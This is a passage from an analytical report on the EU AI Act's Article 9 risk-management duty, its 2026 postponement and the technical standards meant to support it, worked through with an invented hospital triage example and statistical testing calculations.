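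There is a reasonable case for a modest standard when a technology is new. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that releasing driverless cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports using the standard to authorise the first driverless cars, but not keeping it permanently, because a car that is safer than human drivers may later be the most dangerous driverless car on sale.

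Updating the comparison will require better records. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions one by one will become unmanageable as fleets grow. US operators must report certain crashes, but no national rule requires them to report how many miles their cars drive.

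## The duty to reduce risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, to look for the system's risks and reduce them in a set order until the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators of driverless cars ask whether the car is at least as safe as a human driver, but the Act sets no such benchmark.

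If the emergency department is in an EU country and buys its AI from a supplier, the supplier is the provider. The hospital is the *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system professionally, and it has lighter duties than the provider.

### Bans, duties and freedom

The Act bans a short list of uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It allows high-risk uses, subject to preventive duties. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, as it does for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an independent check, such as many medical devices. The Act leaves most other systems largely unregulated, although chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. Annex III lists emergency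 patient triage, so the hospital's AI is high-risk.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read these categories as three ways of treating risk: avoid it, reduce it or accept it. On their account, lawmakers first weigh the harm a system might do against the purpose it serves. They then weigh how much a rule would lower the risk against the burden it would put on companies and authorities. For example, an employer may use AI to infer the emotions of its staff only for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is just as deep in those cases, but the better purpose moves the use from the banned category to the high-risk one.

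The three treatments overlap. Reducing a risk ends in accepting what is left of it, and even a ban can leave some risk in place. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It covers a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so a company may sell a generator that will occasionally produce a forbidden image.

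Providers also help decide which systems count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system on the list may treat it as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and show it to an authority on request. A company that chooses how to measure its own risk has an interest in a low result, a danger Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The triage supplier might argue that its AI merely prepares a nurse's decision. That argument would probably fail, because the exception does not cover systems that profile people, and EU data protection law counts an automated evaluation of somebody's health as profiling.

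### What the provider has to do

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as amended to July 2026, sets out four steps, which the provider must repeat throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
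3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the sale.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.

In the first step, the supplier of the triage AI would list the hazards already described, such as misranked patients and a failure on a busy night. It would also list worse results for patients who speak little of the local language, since discrimination harms a fundamental right.

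The second step is to quantify these hazards. Suppose an early version of the AI misses 8% of urgent cases, which would mean 20 avoidable deaths a year at this hospital. Some misuse is also easy to foresee, even without malice. Tired nurses may accept the AI's ranking without looking at the patient, or the hospital may use the system on children although the supplier built it for adults.

The uncommon stroke that no test patient had is harder to classify. If medical textbooks describe it, the supplier could have foreseen the problem with ordinary effort, and its absence from the test data is no excuse. If nobody has described it yet, the first step does not cover it, and the supplier can deal with it only in the third step, after some patients have had it.

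The wording has a small gap. The fourth step mentions only risks found in the first, which covers intended use, so taken alone it would let a provider estimate the danger of misuse without acting on it. A later paragraph closes most of the gap by requiring providers to design out or reduce the risks they have identified and evaluated in any of the steps.

Providers must test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. This stops a company from choosing a threshold after the test to fit its product's results. The Act gives no figures and does not specify how certain the result must be. If the supplier sets a maximum miss rate of 3% with a nurse's check, the earlier trial of 500 urgent patients seems to meet it, with 2% missed, but the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. The supplier would need a trial of about 1,200 urgent patients,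 with the same share missed, to bring the top of the confidence interval just below 3%. Article 9 does not clearly require the larger trial.

The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already manages risk under another EU law may combine the two processes, so the provider of a triage system that is also a medical device can keep one set of records.

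### The order of measures

Article 9 sets an order for the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development. Where appropriate, it then adds controls for the risks that it cannot eliminate. Finally, it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. With invented figures, the triage supplier might progress like this:

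| Stage | Urgent cases missed | Avoidable deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 8% (400) | 20 |
| Redesign: more training data on unusual cases | 4% (200) | 10 |
| Control: a nurse checks each ranking, without training | 3% (150) | 7.5 |
| Information and training: nurses know where the AI is weak | 2% (100) | 5 |

The order matters because a warning takes the provider little effort and leaves others to deal with the risk. Without the required order, the provider could keep the early version, write in the manual that the AI often misses unusual cases, and leave the nurses to find them. Article 9 allows the provider to rely on the manual only for risks that remain after design and controls.

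The supplier can build the software so that no patient goes to the back of the queue until a nurse confirms it, but only the hospital can provide the nurse. Article 9 therefore requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of a deployer, and the setting in which it will probably use the system. A supplier that also sells to small hospitals with one nurse on duty at night cannot assume that the check will work there as it does in a teaching hospital.

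Measures can also interfere with one another. For example, a more sensitive AI might raise so many false alarms that nurses start to ignore them. Providers must take such interactions into account and find "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Risks outside the duty

Paragraph 3 limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate by developing or designing the system differently, or by supplying adequate technical information. This excludes harms the provider can do nothing about, such as patient deaths caused by a hospital closing half its beds.

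Taken literally, though, the paragraph would exclude from Article 9 any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, so the provider would not have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. Suppose the AI ranks patients almost at random on one night in a thousand, and no redesign or warning helps. Strangely, the provider could ignore this fault even though it would have to examine every fault it could repair.

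A better reading is that paragraph 3 excludes dangers that come from outside the system, such as closed beds, but not the part of the system's own risk that remains after every measure, because Article 9 requires a judgment on the overall residual risk. Few serious risks would then be wholly outside the duty, since information nearly always helps a little. The supplier can at least tell the hospital never to rely on the AI alone. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

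### The judgment at the end

After taking these measures, the provider may sell the system only if the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who judges this or by what test.

This requirement applies in addition to the order of measures. A supplier that has done everything technically feasible must still keep its product off the market if the remaining risk is too high. Fraser and Bello y Villarino made this point about the draft Act, for cases where the remaining risk is intolerably high relative to the benefit.

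Judging the hazards together can lead to a different conclusion from judging each one separately. Suppose that, with the AI and the nurse's check, five patients a year die because the system missed them, six because false alarms delayed their treatment and five because of breakdowns. If staff without the AI caused fifteen avoidable deaths a year in total, each hazard would look modest by comparison, but together they cause sixteen deaths, so the hospital would be better off without the system. Article 9 does not require this comparison with staff, though a sensible provider would make it.

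### Dealing with what remains

Article 13 is one of three other parts of the Act that deal with the remaining risk once a system is in use. It requires instructions that include the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, in which it may be dangerous. Under the Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9, the residual risks that the provider had judged acceptable also had to be "communicated to the user". The final Article 9 omits this requirement. The hospital will therefore learn how often the AI missed urgent cases in tests, but the supplier need not explain which remaining risks it accepted or why. This is a loss for the hospital, which has to decide whether to expose its patients to those risks.

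Article 14 requires human oversight, particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements. The overseer must be able to disregard the system's output and stop the system. During drafting, lawmakers relaxed the requirement that overseers understand the system. The Commission's draft required them to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The Parliament's 2023 amendments, which EUR-Lex prints beside that draft, changed this to "sufficiently understand" the relevant ones, and the final Act uses "properly understand". Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so the change makes the duty possible to fulfil. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A nurse in the emergency department who needs a manager's permission to move a patient forward does not have that authority.

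Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This *post-market monitoring* supplies the data for the third step of Article 9. If reports from several hospitals show that the AI misses the unusual stroke, the provider must estimate the new risk, reduce it, and judge again whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Monitoring works only if somebody notices the mistakes. If a hospital records the death of a patient in the queue as a death from stroke, it will report nothing to the supplier. Monitoring also comes too late to save the first patients with the unusual stroke, so it cannot make up for a poor search for risks before the sale.

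### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its changes in 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The final text, published in July 2024, combines phrases from all three:

| Question | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the provider identify? | Known and foreseeable | Known and foreseeable, "most likely to occur" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" |
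| Are some risks outside the duty? | No | Those that design or technical information cannot reasonably address | No | As in the Council's text |
| How far must design reduce risk? | "As far as possible" | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| What must the remaining risk be? | "Judged acceptable" | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |

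Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote while the three institutions were still negotiating the Act. They objected to the phrase "as far as possible" but conceded that it had symbolic value, as a signal that Europe would not tolerate reckless companies. They argued that in practice it would let the people who shape technical standards and industry practice decide when to stop reducing risk, although those people had no political mandate to do so.

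They also thought the Council's phrase "most likely to occur" was perhaps too narrow. A provider could have used it to ignore rare disasters, which account for much of AI's danger, and lawmakers were right to drop it. They generally preferred the Parliament's text, which was more open about weighing costs and benefits.

Much of what they liked in the Parliament's version was left out of the final Article 9, including the proposals that providers weigh measures against the system's potential benefits and involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The final text keeps the Parliament's phrase "appropriate and targeted" but replaces its call for "proportionate" implementation with the vaguer "appropriate balance".

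Another criticism was that the draft left out *organisational* risk management, meaning how a company assigns responsibility for risk internally. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose analysis Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss, suggested that the duty should cover this too. Listing hazards is of little use if the engineers who list them cannot delay a launch. Lawmakers did not add organisational risk management to Article 9, but Article 17 requires a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This partly answers the criticism, since the company must at least name somebody as responsible, but it does not guarantee that this person can delay a launch if the sales department objects.

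### Whether the result is ALARP

Legal scholars disagree about what the final wording requires. Some read it as ALARP, so that a provider may stop when a further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Others think it permits an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because lawmakers removed "as far as possible" and the Act is also meant to support innovation. A third view is that the Act bars providers from weighing a system's usefulness against its risks.

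Article 9 never mentions cost, benefit or disproportion. "Technically feasible" refers to what engineers can do, whatever it costs. Suppose a redesign would cost the supplier €40 million a year and prevent one death a year, valued at €2 million. The cost is 20 times the benefit, so the supplier would not have to make the change under ALARP, even with a disproportion factor of 10. Read literally, Article 9 would still require the redesign because it is technically feasible.

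Article 9 may require less than ALARP does for controls. ALARP with a factor of 3 would require the second check by a doctor, because it costs only twice its benefit. Article 9 requires only "adequate" controls "where appropriate", and the supplier could argue that the nurse's check is adequate. The supplier would still have to show that five deaths a year are acceptable, but could use a test other than ALARP.

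ALARP also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave out a precaution. Article 9 requires the provider to document its risk management, which helps an inspector, but contains no presumption that a missing precaution was necessary.

The best argument for the ALARP reading relies on the qualifying words around "technically feasible". The design has to be "adequate", paragraph 3 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" address, and paragraph 4 calls for balance. Courts also use the general principle of proportionality in EU law when they interpret legislation. A judge could well decide that adequate design does not require spending €40 million to prevent one death.

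The drafting history suggests the opposite, at least for cost-benefit analysis. The Parliament proposed the phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and a weighing of benefits, but negotiators dropped both. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" was workable only if courts read it together with the reasonableness clauses elsewhere in the Parliament's text. They suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" because it does not depend on such clauses. Lawmakers then kept "as far as technically feasible" but removed several of the reasonableness clauses, so the warning applies more to the final Act than to the draft.

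ALARP looks like a sensible way to fill a gap in Article 9, but it is not in the article's text. A provider that rejects a feasible redesign as grossly too expensive takes a legal risk until a court or the Commission's guidance settles whether Article 9 allows this.

If the triage supplier's AI is a medical device, the benefit-risk ratio in medical device law also matters. That law explicitly counts benefits to patients and Article 9 does not, so the same redesign might be unnecessary under one law and compulsory under the other. A supplier that rejects a redesign because it would slow the sorting too much can rely on the ratio under device law, but under Article 9 it would have to base the same argument on words such as "adequate" and "balance".

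### The postponement

Article 9 should have applied to the listed uses from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and moved it. The new dates are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
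| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

An emergency triage system may be both a listed use and a medical device. The December 2027 date seems to apply to it, since being a medical device does not take it off the list.

The delay happened mainly because the supporting material was not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards meant to spell out the duties. Many governments were also late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of a national contact point for the Act: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.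 The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than it was worth.

The delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the duty. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new date may stay there, and the provider may keep selling units of the same model, without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. (The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter for public hospitals.) If the supplier sells its first triage system in November 2027, it can offer the same model to private hospitals for years. A major redesign would bring the system under Article 9, so the supplier has a reason to avoid one, even if it would halve the number of missed patients.

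Critics of the amendment disagree about what was wrong with it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU only gained time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

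As a description of Article 9, the complaint that only the dates moved is accurate. The amendment did not change a word of it, and the Future of Privacy Forum likewise finds the Act's core obligations untouched. But the amendment did change several of the rules around it:

- It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency does not make the product high-risk.
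- It moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write matching ones into machinery law by August 2028.
- Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently. They must take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.
- The Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans instead of a compulsory one.

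Weaker staff training matters most for the triage system, because the nurse's check depends on the nurse knowing where the AI fails. The hospital will still have to give the staff who oversee it the necessary training once the high-risk rules apply.

Delaying Article 9 also delays the protection it provides. If the article would have led the supplier to build in the nurse's check in August 2026, and nothing else did, six or seven more people would die at this one hospital during the 16 months without the check. Without standards or a functioning regulator, however, providers might have spent heavily on paperwork that made nobody safer. That is a fair reason for some delay, but only if the missing standards and authorities are ready by the end of 2027.

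### Preventive duties already in force elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, recruitment and lending. Companies must have plans for managing risk and protecting users, ensure human supervision, and keep documents that prove they have done so. They must also be able to explain the system's results as far as this is technically feasible. The EU instead uses technical feasibility to set how much risk a company must design out.

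The Korean duties are lighter in other ways. The law bans no uses, and it requires companies to manage risk but does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Under the EU Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

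China relies more on state checks than the EU does. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so this preventive duty reflects a rather different idea of harm.

The EU AI Act's stricter rules on triage systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, apart from the right to sue, a hospital patient in Madrid is protected from a bad triage system mainly by the law on medical devices. A patient in Seoul already has the protection of South Korea's AI law, which is more modest but in force.

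## What standards require and whether compliance lowers risk

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risk until the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify test methods or error rates. The EU leaves those details to technical standards. The triage supplier could meet the article in its own way, but would then have to convince an inspector that its method was good enough. A standard gives the supplier and the inspector the same list of things to check.

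### How a standard acquires legal force

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to use it. Those that do gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For AI, the procedure is as follows:

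1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a request from 2023, covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the draft. Its experts join through their national bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
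3. National bodies comment and vote on the draft in an *enquiry*, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission compares the published standard with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation. They also explain that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a supplier can ignore every "should" and still conform.

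Under the presumption, an authority that doubts the triage system must prove that the supplier's risk management fails to satisfy Article 9, whereas otherwise the supplier would have to prove that it does. Because the authority can still disprove compliance, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, slightly overstates the effect in describing manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

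The presumption does not prove that the system is safe, or even that the supplier followed the standard. For most of the listed uses, suppliers assess their own conformity, so an outsider may not examine the claim until something goes wrong. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers, so a supplier that follows a quality management standard gains no presumption that its AI misses few patients.

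### Which standards are ready

CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee a faster procedure because its work was so late. Under the decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry may skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but a mistake that a national body finds may still be published.

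The first important draft, on quality management, failed in the enquiry that closed in January 2026. It drew 1,288 comments and too few votes to pass, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version, EN 18286, on 12 July. It became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

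It was still the only one on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its briefing. The table combines information from that briefing, ETUC's newsletter and the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. In the table, "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
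| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229 (several parts) | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Draft |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Draft, in enquiry until February 2026 |
| prEN 18281 and prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Testing the accuracy of vision and language systems | Drafts |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft |
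| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft |

EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. EN 18286 gives the triage supplier a way to organise its work, but a separate standard on judging the remaining risk is unfinished. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the duties for listed uses begin. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

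### Prescribing a process or a result

A standard can prescribe a process the company must follow or a result the product must achieve. For example, "Test the AI on patients of all ages and record its errors" prescribes a process, while "Miss no more than 2% of urgent cases" prescribes a result.

The Commission's request allows standards based on process. It asks for accuracy rules that require providers to choose suitable metrics, declare the level their system reaches and measure it reliably. It asks for specific metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified".

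Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set figures that suit every use, because a miss rate that is tolerable in a filter for online comments would be unacceptable in a tool for diagnosing disease. They propose that general standards set the methods and that a separate *profile* for each sector set the figures. In triage, one of their examples, a clinical profile could set a minimum share of urgent cases to catch and a minimum share of minor cases to recognise as minor, and require that the AI's stated confidence be reliable for each group of patients.

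Such a profile would need at least the first two figures. If it limited only missed cases, the supplier could comply by sending everyone to the front of the queue. Any standard that prescribes a result has this problem, because a company will aim at whatever the standard measures and may neglect the rest. A standard that prescribes a process can cover hazards for which nobody has set a limit, but a company can complete every step and still sell a poor product.

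### The draft standard on AI risk management

prEN 18228, the draft that CEN-CENELEC sent out in May 2026, prescribes a process. It covers a system's risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the company. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by a German engineering association that advises companies on AI, summarises the process. With the draft's own list of clauses, it gives roughly the following sequence for the triage supplier:

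1. **Set the criteria.** The supplier's management adopts a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable. The supplier then sets criteria for individual residual risks and, separately, for the overall residual risk. It might require that the system miss no more than 3% of urgent cases, and that all its hazards together cause fewer deaths than staff do without it.
2. **Analyse the risks.** The supplier describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and traces how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, the AI may interpret an unfamiliar description of chest pain as indigestion. A patient having a heart attack then waits without anyone watching, and dies.
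3. **Evaluate and test.** It estimates the probability and severity of each harm, compares the result with its criteria, and tests the system according to a written plan.
4. **Control the risks.** It follows the same order as Article 9: design, then protective measures, then information and training.
5. **Judge what remains.** It evaluates each residual risk, checks that it has dealt with every hazard it identified, and evaluates the overall residual risk. If that is unacceptable, it may not sell the system.
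6. **Keep watching.** It reviews the whole process before the sale. Afterwards, it collects reports from hospitals and acts on them.

The supplier keeps the records in a *risk management file*, which an inspector can read. VDE adds that the supplier must describe acceptable residual risks in the instructions for use. If the final standard requires this, it will restore a requirement that lawmakers removed from Article 9, and the hospital will learn which risks the supplier decided to leave in place.

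The first step is the weak point, because the draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one supplier sets its limit at 3% of urgent cases missed and a competitor chooses 6%, because hospital staff miss that many without AI. Both carry out the six steps properly, and each product just meets its own limit. In a hospital with 5,000 urgent cases a year, the first product would lead to 7.5 avoidable deaths and the second to 15.

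The draft does restrict the choice somewhat. Providers must take account of the *state of the art*, which means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If most triage systems on the market missed about 2% of urgent cases, the competitor would find it hard to defend a 6% limit. A new kind of product may have no accepted practice, which gives the provider much more freedom. An annex covers evidence for the criteria, but it is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

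### Three older frameworks

The draft is closely related to ISO 14971, the medical device standard, which also requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 deals with physical harm to people, property and the environment, while the AI draft also covers fundamental rights. ISO 14971 also has a clause on benefit-risk analysis, which lets a manufacturer keep a device whose residual risk fails the criteria if the medical benefits outweigh that risk. The AI draft's list of clauses has no such heading, which is consistent with Article 9, as that article does not mention benefits. A supplier whose triage AI is also a medical device may therefore have to justify the same residual risk in two different ways.

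ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. Auditors already certify companies against it. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the AI Act, so it asked for EN 18286 instead. CEN and CENELEC have been considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but according to ETUC's newsletter, they do not intend it to be harmonised under the Act. A supplier can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show the hospital that it manages AI in an orderly way, but the certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

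The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance with four functions: *govern* (setting responsibilities and the organisation's tolerance for risk), *map* (identifying the setting and the possible harms), *measure* (assessing those harms) and *manage* (deciding what to do about them). The framework does not prescribe what the tolerance for risk should be. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests just over 200 actions.

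| Framework | Who uses it | Who sets the acceptable level | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Providers of AI systems | The provider | None until the Commission cites a final version |
| ISO 14971 | Makers of medical devices | The manufacturer | None (its European edition has one under device law) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | The organisation | None |
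| NIST framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | The organisation | None |

### Certifying a measured failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would prescribe a result instead. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer then tests the system and receives a certificate only if the upper end of the margin of error for its failure rate is below the limit. Anyone can repeat the test and refute the certificate, whereas a file of procedures is harder to refute. The developer can't adjust the limit to suit its product because the authority has already published the limit.

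The simplest test of this kind counts failures. Suppose an authority wants 95% confidence that the triage AI misses fewer than 2% of urgent cases. If the true miss rate were 2%, the AI would handle any one urgent case correctly with probability 0.98, and *n* cases in a row with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The authority needs enough cases to bring that probability down to 5%. For a limit of *p*, the condition is

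*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*, so *n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

With *p* at 2%, *n* is 149, so if the AI misses none of 149 urgent cases, the authority can reject a miss rate of 2% or more at 95% confidence. Since *n* is about 3 divided by *p*, a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million cases without a miss. The emergency department sees 149 urgent patients in 11 days, but it would need 600 years to see 3 million.

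The small test will often fail a good system. An AI with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of the 149 cases. The authority could allow one miss if it raised the number of cases to 236. It should also count each supplier's failed attempts. If a supplier tests 20 versions that each miss 2% of urgent cases, on average one will pass, and the supplier could submit only that one.

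Levy and Perl use a more cautious formula, *Hoeffding's inequality*, which also works for averages of scores between 0 and 1. If the test finds no failures, showing that a rate is below *p* takes *ln(1/α) / (2p²)* cases, where *α* is the accepted chance of error. Because *p* is squared, the numbers grow quickly:

| What the test must show | Confidence | Counting failures | Hoeffding's inequality |
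|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 95% | 149 | 3,745 |
| Below one in a million | 95% | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Below one in a billion | 99% | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

The last row matters because Levy and Perl's example, an emergency braking system for cars, uses a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion hours. At a thousand tests a second, the last figure in the table would take about 73 million years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and might force developers to abandon safe systems, but at this limit it rules out every system. Their example also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour, although a camera records many thousands of images in an hour. They present the example as a proof of concept and did not certify a real braking system.

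The testing tools RoMA and gRoMA require fewer tests because they estimate how often rare failures occur instead of waiting to observe them. RoMA takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies with glare or noise. It records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy, fits a bell curve to those scores, and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

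RoMA's estimates can be accurate. In one comparison on a language model, it estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of alterations were harmless, while exact counts gave 94.61% and 93.84%. But the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. The scores in that test also did not follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method gives no formal guarantee in such cases.

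A more serious limitation for triage is that gRoMA starts only from inputs the system already classifies correctly. It measures how often a small disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, so the triage AI could miss 4% of urgent patients and still receive an excellent score. An authority that wanted to know the miss rate would have to count the missed patients separately.

Counting misses is valid only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use and were drawn independently. If all 149 came from daytime shifts at a teaching hospital, the result is weak evidence about night shifts at a small one. The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate. If 2% of urgent patients speak little of the local language, a random sample of 149 will contain about three of them, and the test could fail to detect a high miss rate in that group. To certify the same limit for them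 alone, the authority would need 149 urgent patients from that group, which would take this hospital about 18 months. Similarly, if one urgent patient in 1,000 has the uncommon stroke and the AI misses every one, there is an 86% chance that the sample will contain no such patient.

Levy and Perl would also require a certified system to be retested after any material update or any change in where people use it, so a supplier that updates its AI every month may need 149 new cases each time.

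Moderately frequent failures, such as missed urgent cases, are practical to measure, and the hospital learns more from the result than from a file of procedures. Nobody can run enough tests to measure very rare failures, so regulators have to rely partly on how engineers designed the system. Aviation does this too. Its billion-hour figure is a target for design and analysis, and its software standard, DO-178, prescribes a controlled process from requirements to code. Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper for the claim that no airliner had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178.

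That record leaves out accidents like the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. Checking code against its requirements does not prevent accidents caused by the requirements themselves.

### Whether companies that comply cause less harm

If companies that follow a safety standard have fewer accidents, the standard may have made them safer, or safer companies may have been more willing to adopt it. The second explanation is a *selection effect*. Suppose careful suppliers sell triage systems that miss 2% of urgent cases and careless ones sell systems that miss 6%. If only the careful suppliers seek certification, and certification changes nothing about their products, certified systems will still miss urgent cases at a third of the rate of the others.

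That certificate would help a hospital choose the better product. But a legislature would gain nothing by making it compulsory, because careless suppliers would get the certificate and still miss 6%. Studies of voluntary certification therefore help to justify a legal duty only if they separate any improvement certification causes from the tendency of better suppliers to seek it.

The best evidence on whether compliance lowers risk comes from workplace safety. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), the economists David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching adopters of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not adopted it. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. This weak result is not surprising, because ISO 9001 is meant to make products consistent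 rather than to protect workers. Still, it is a reason not to expect a quality management standard such as EN 18286 to reduce harm by itself.

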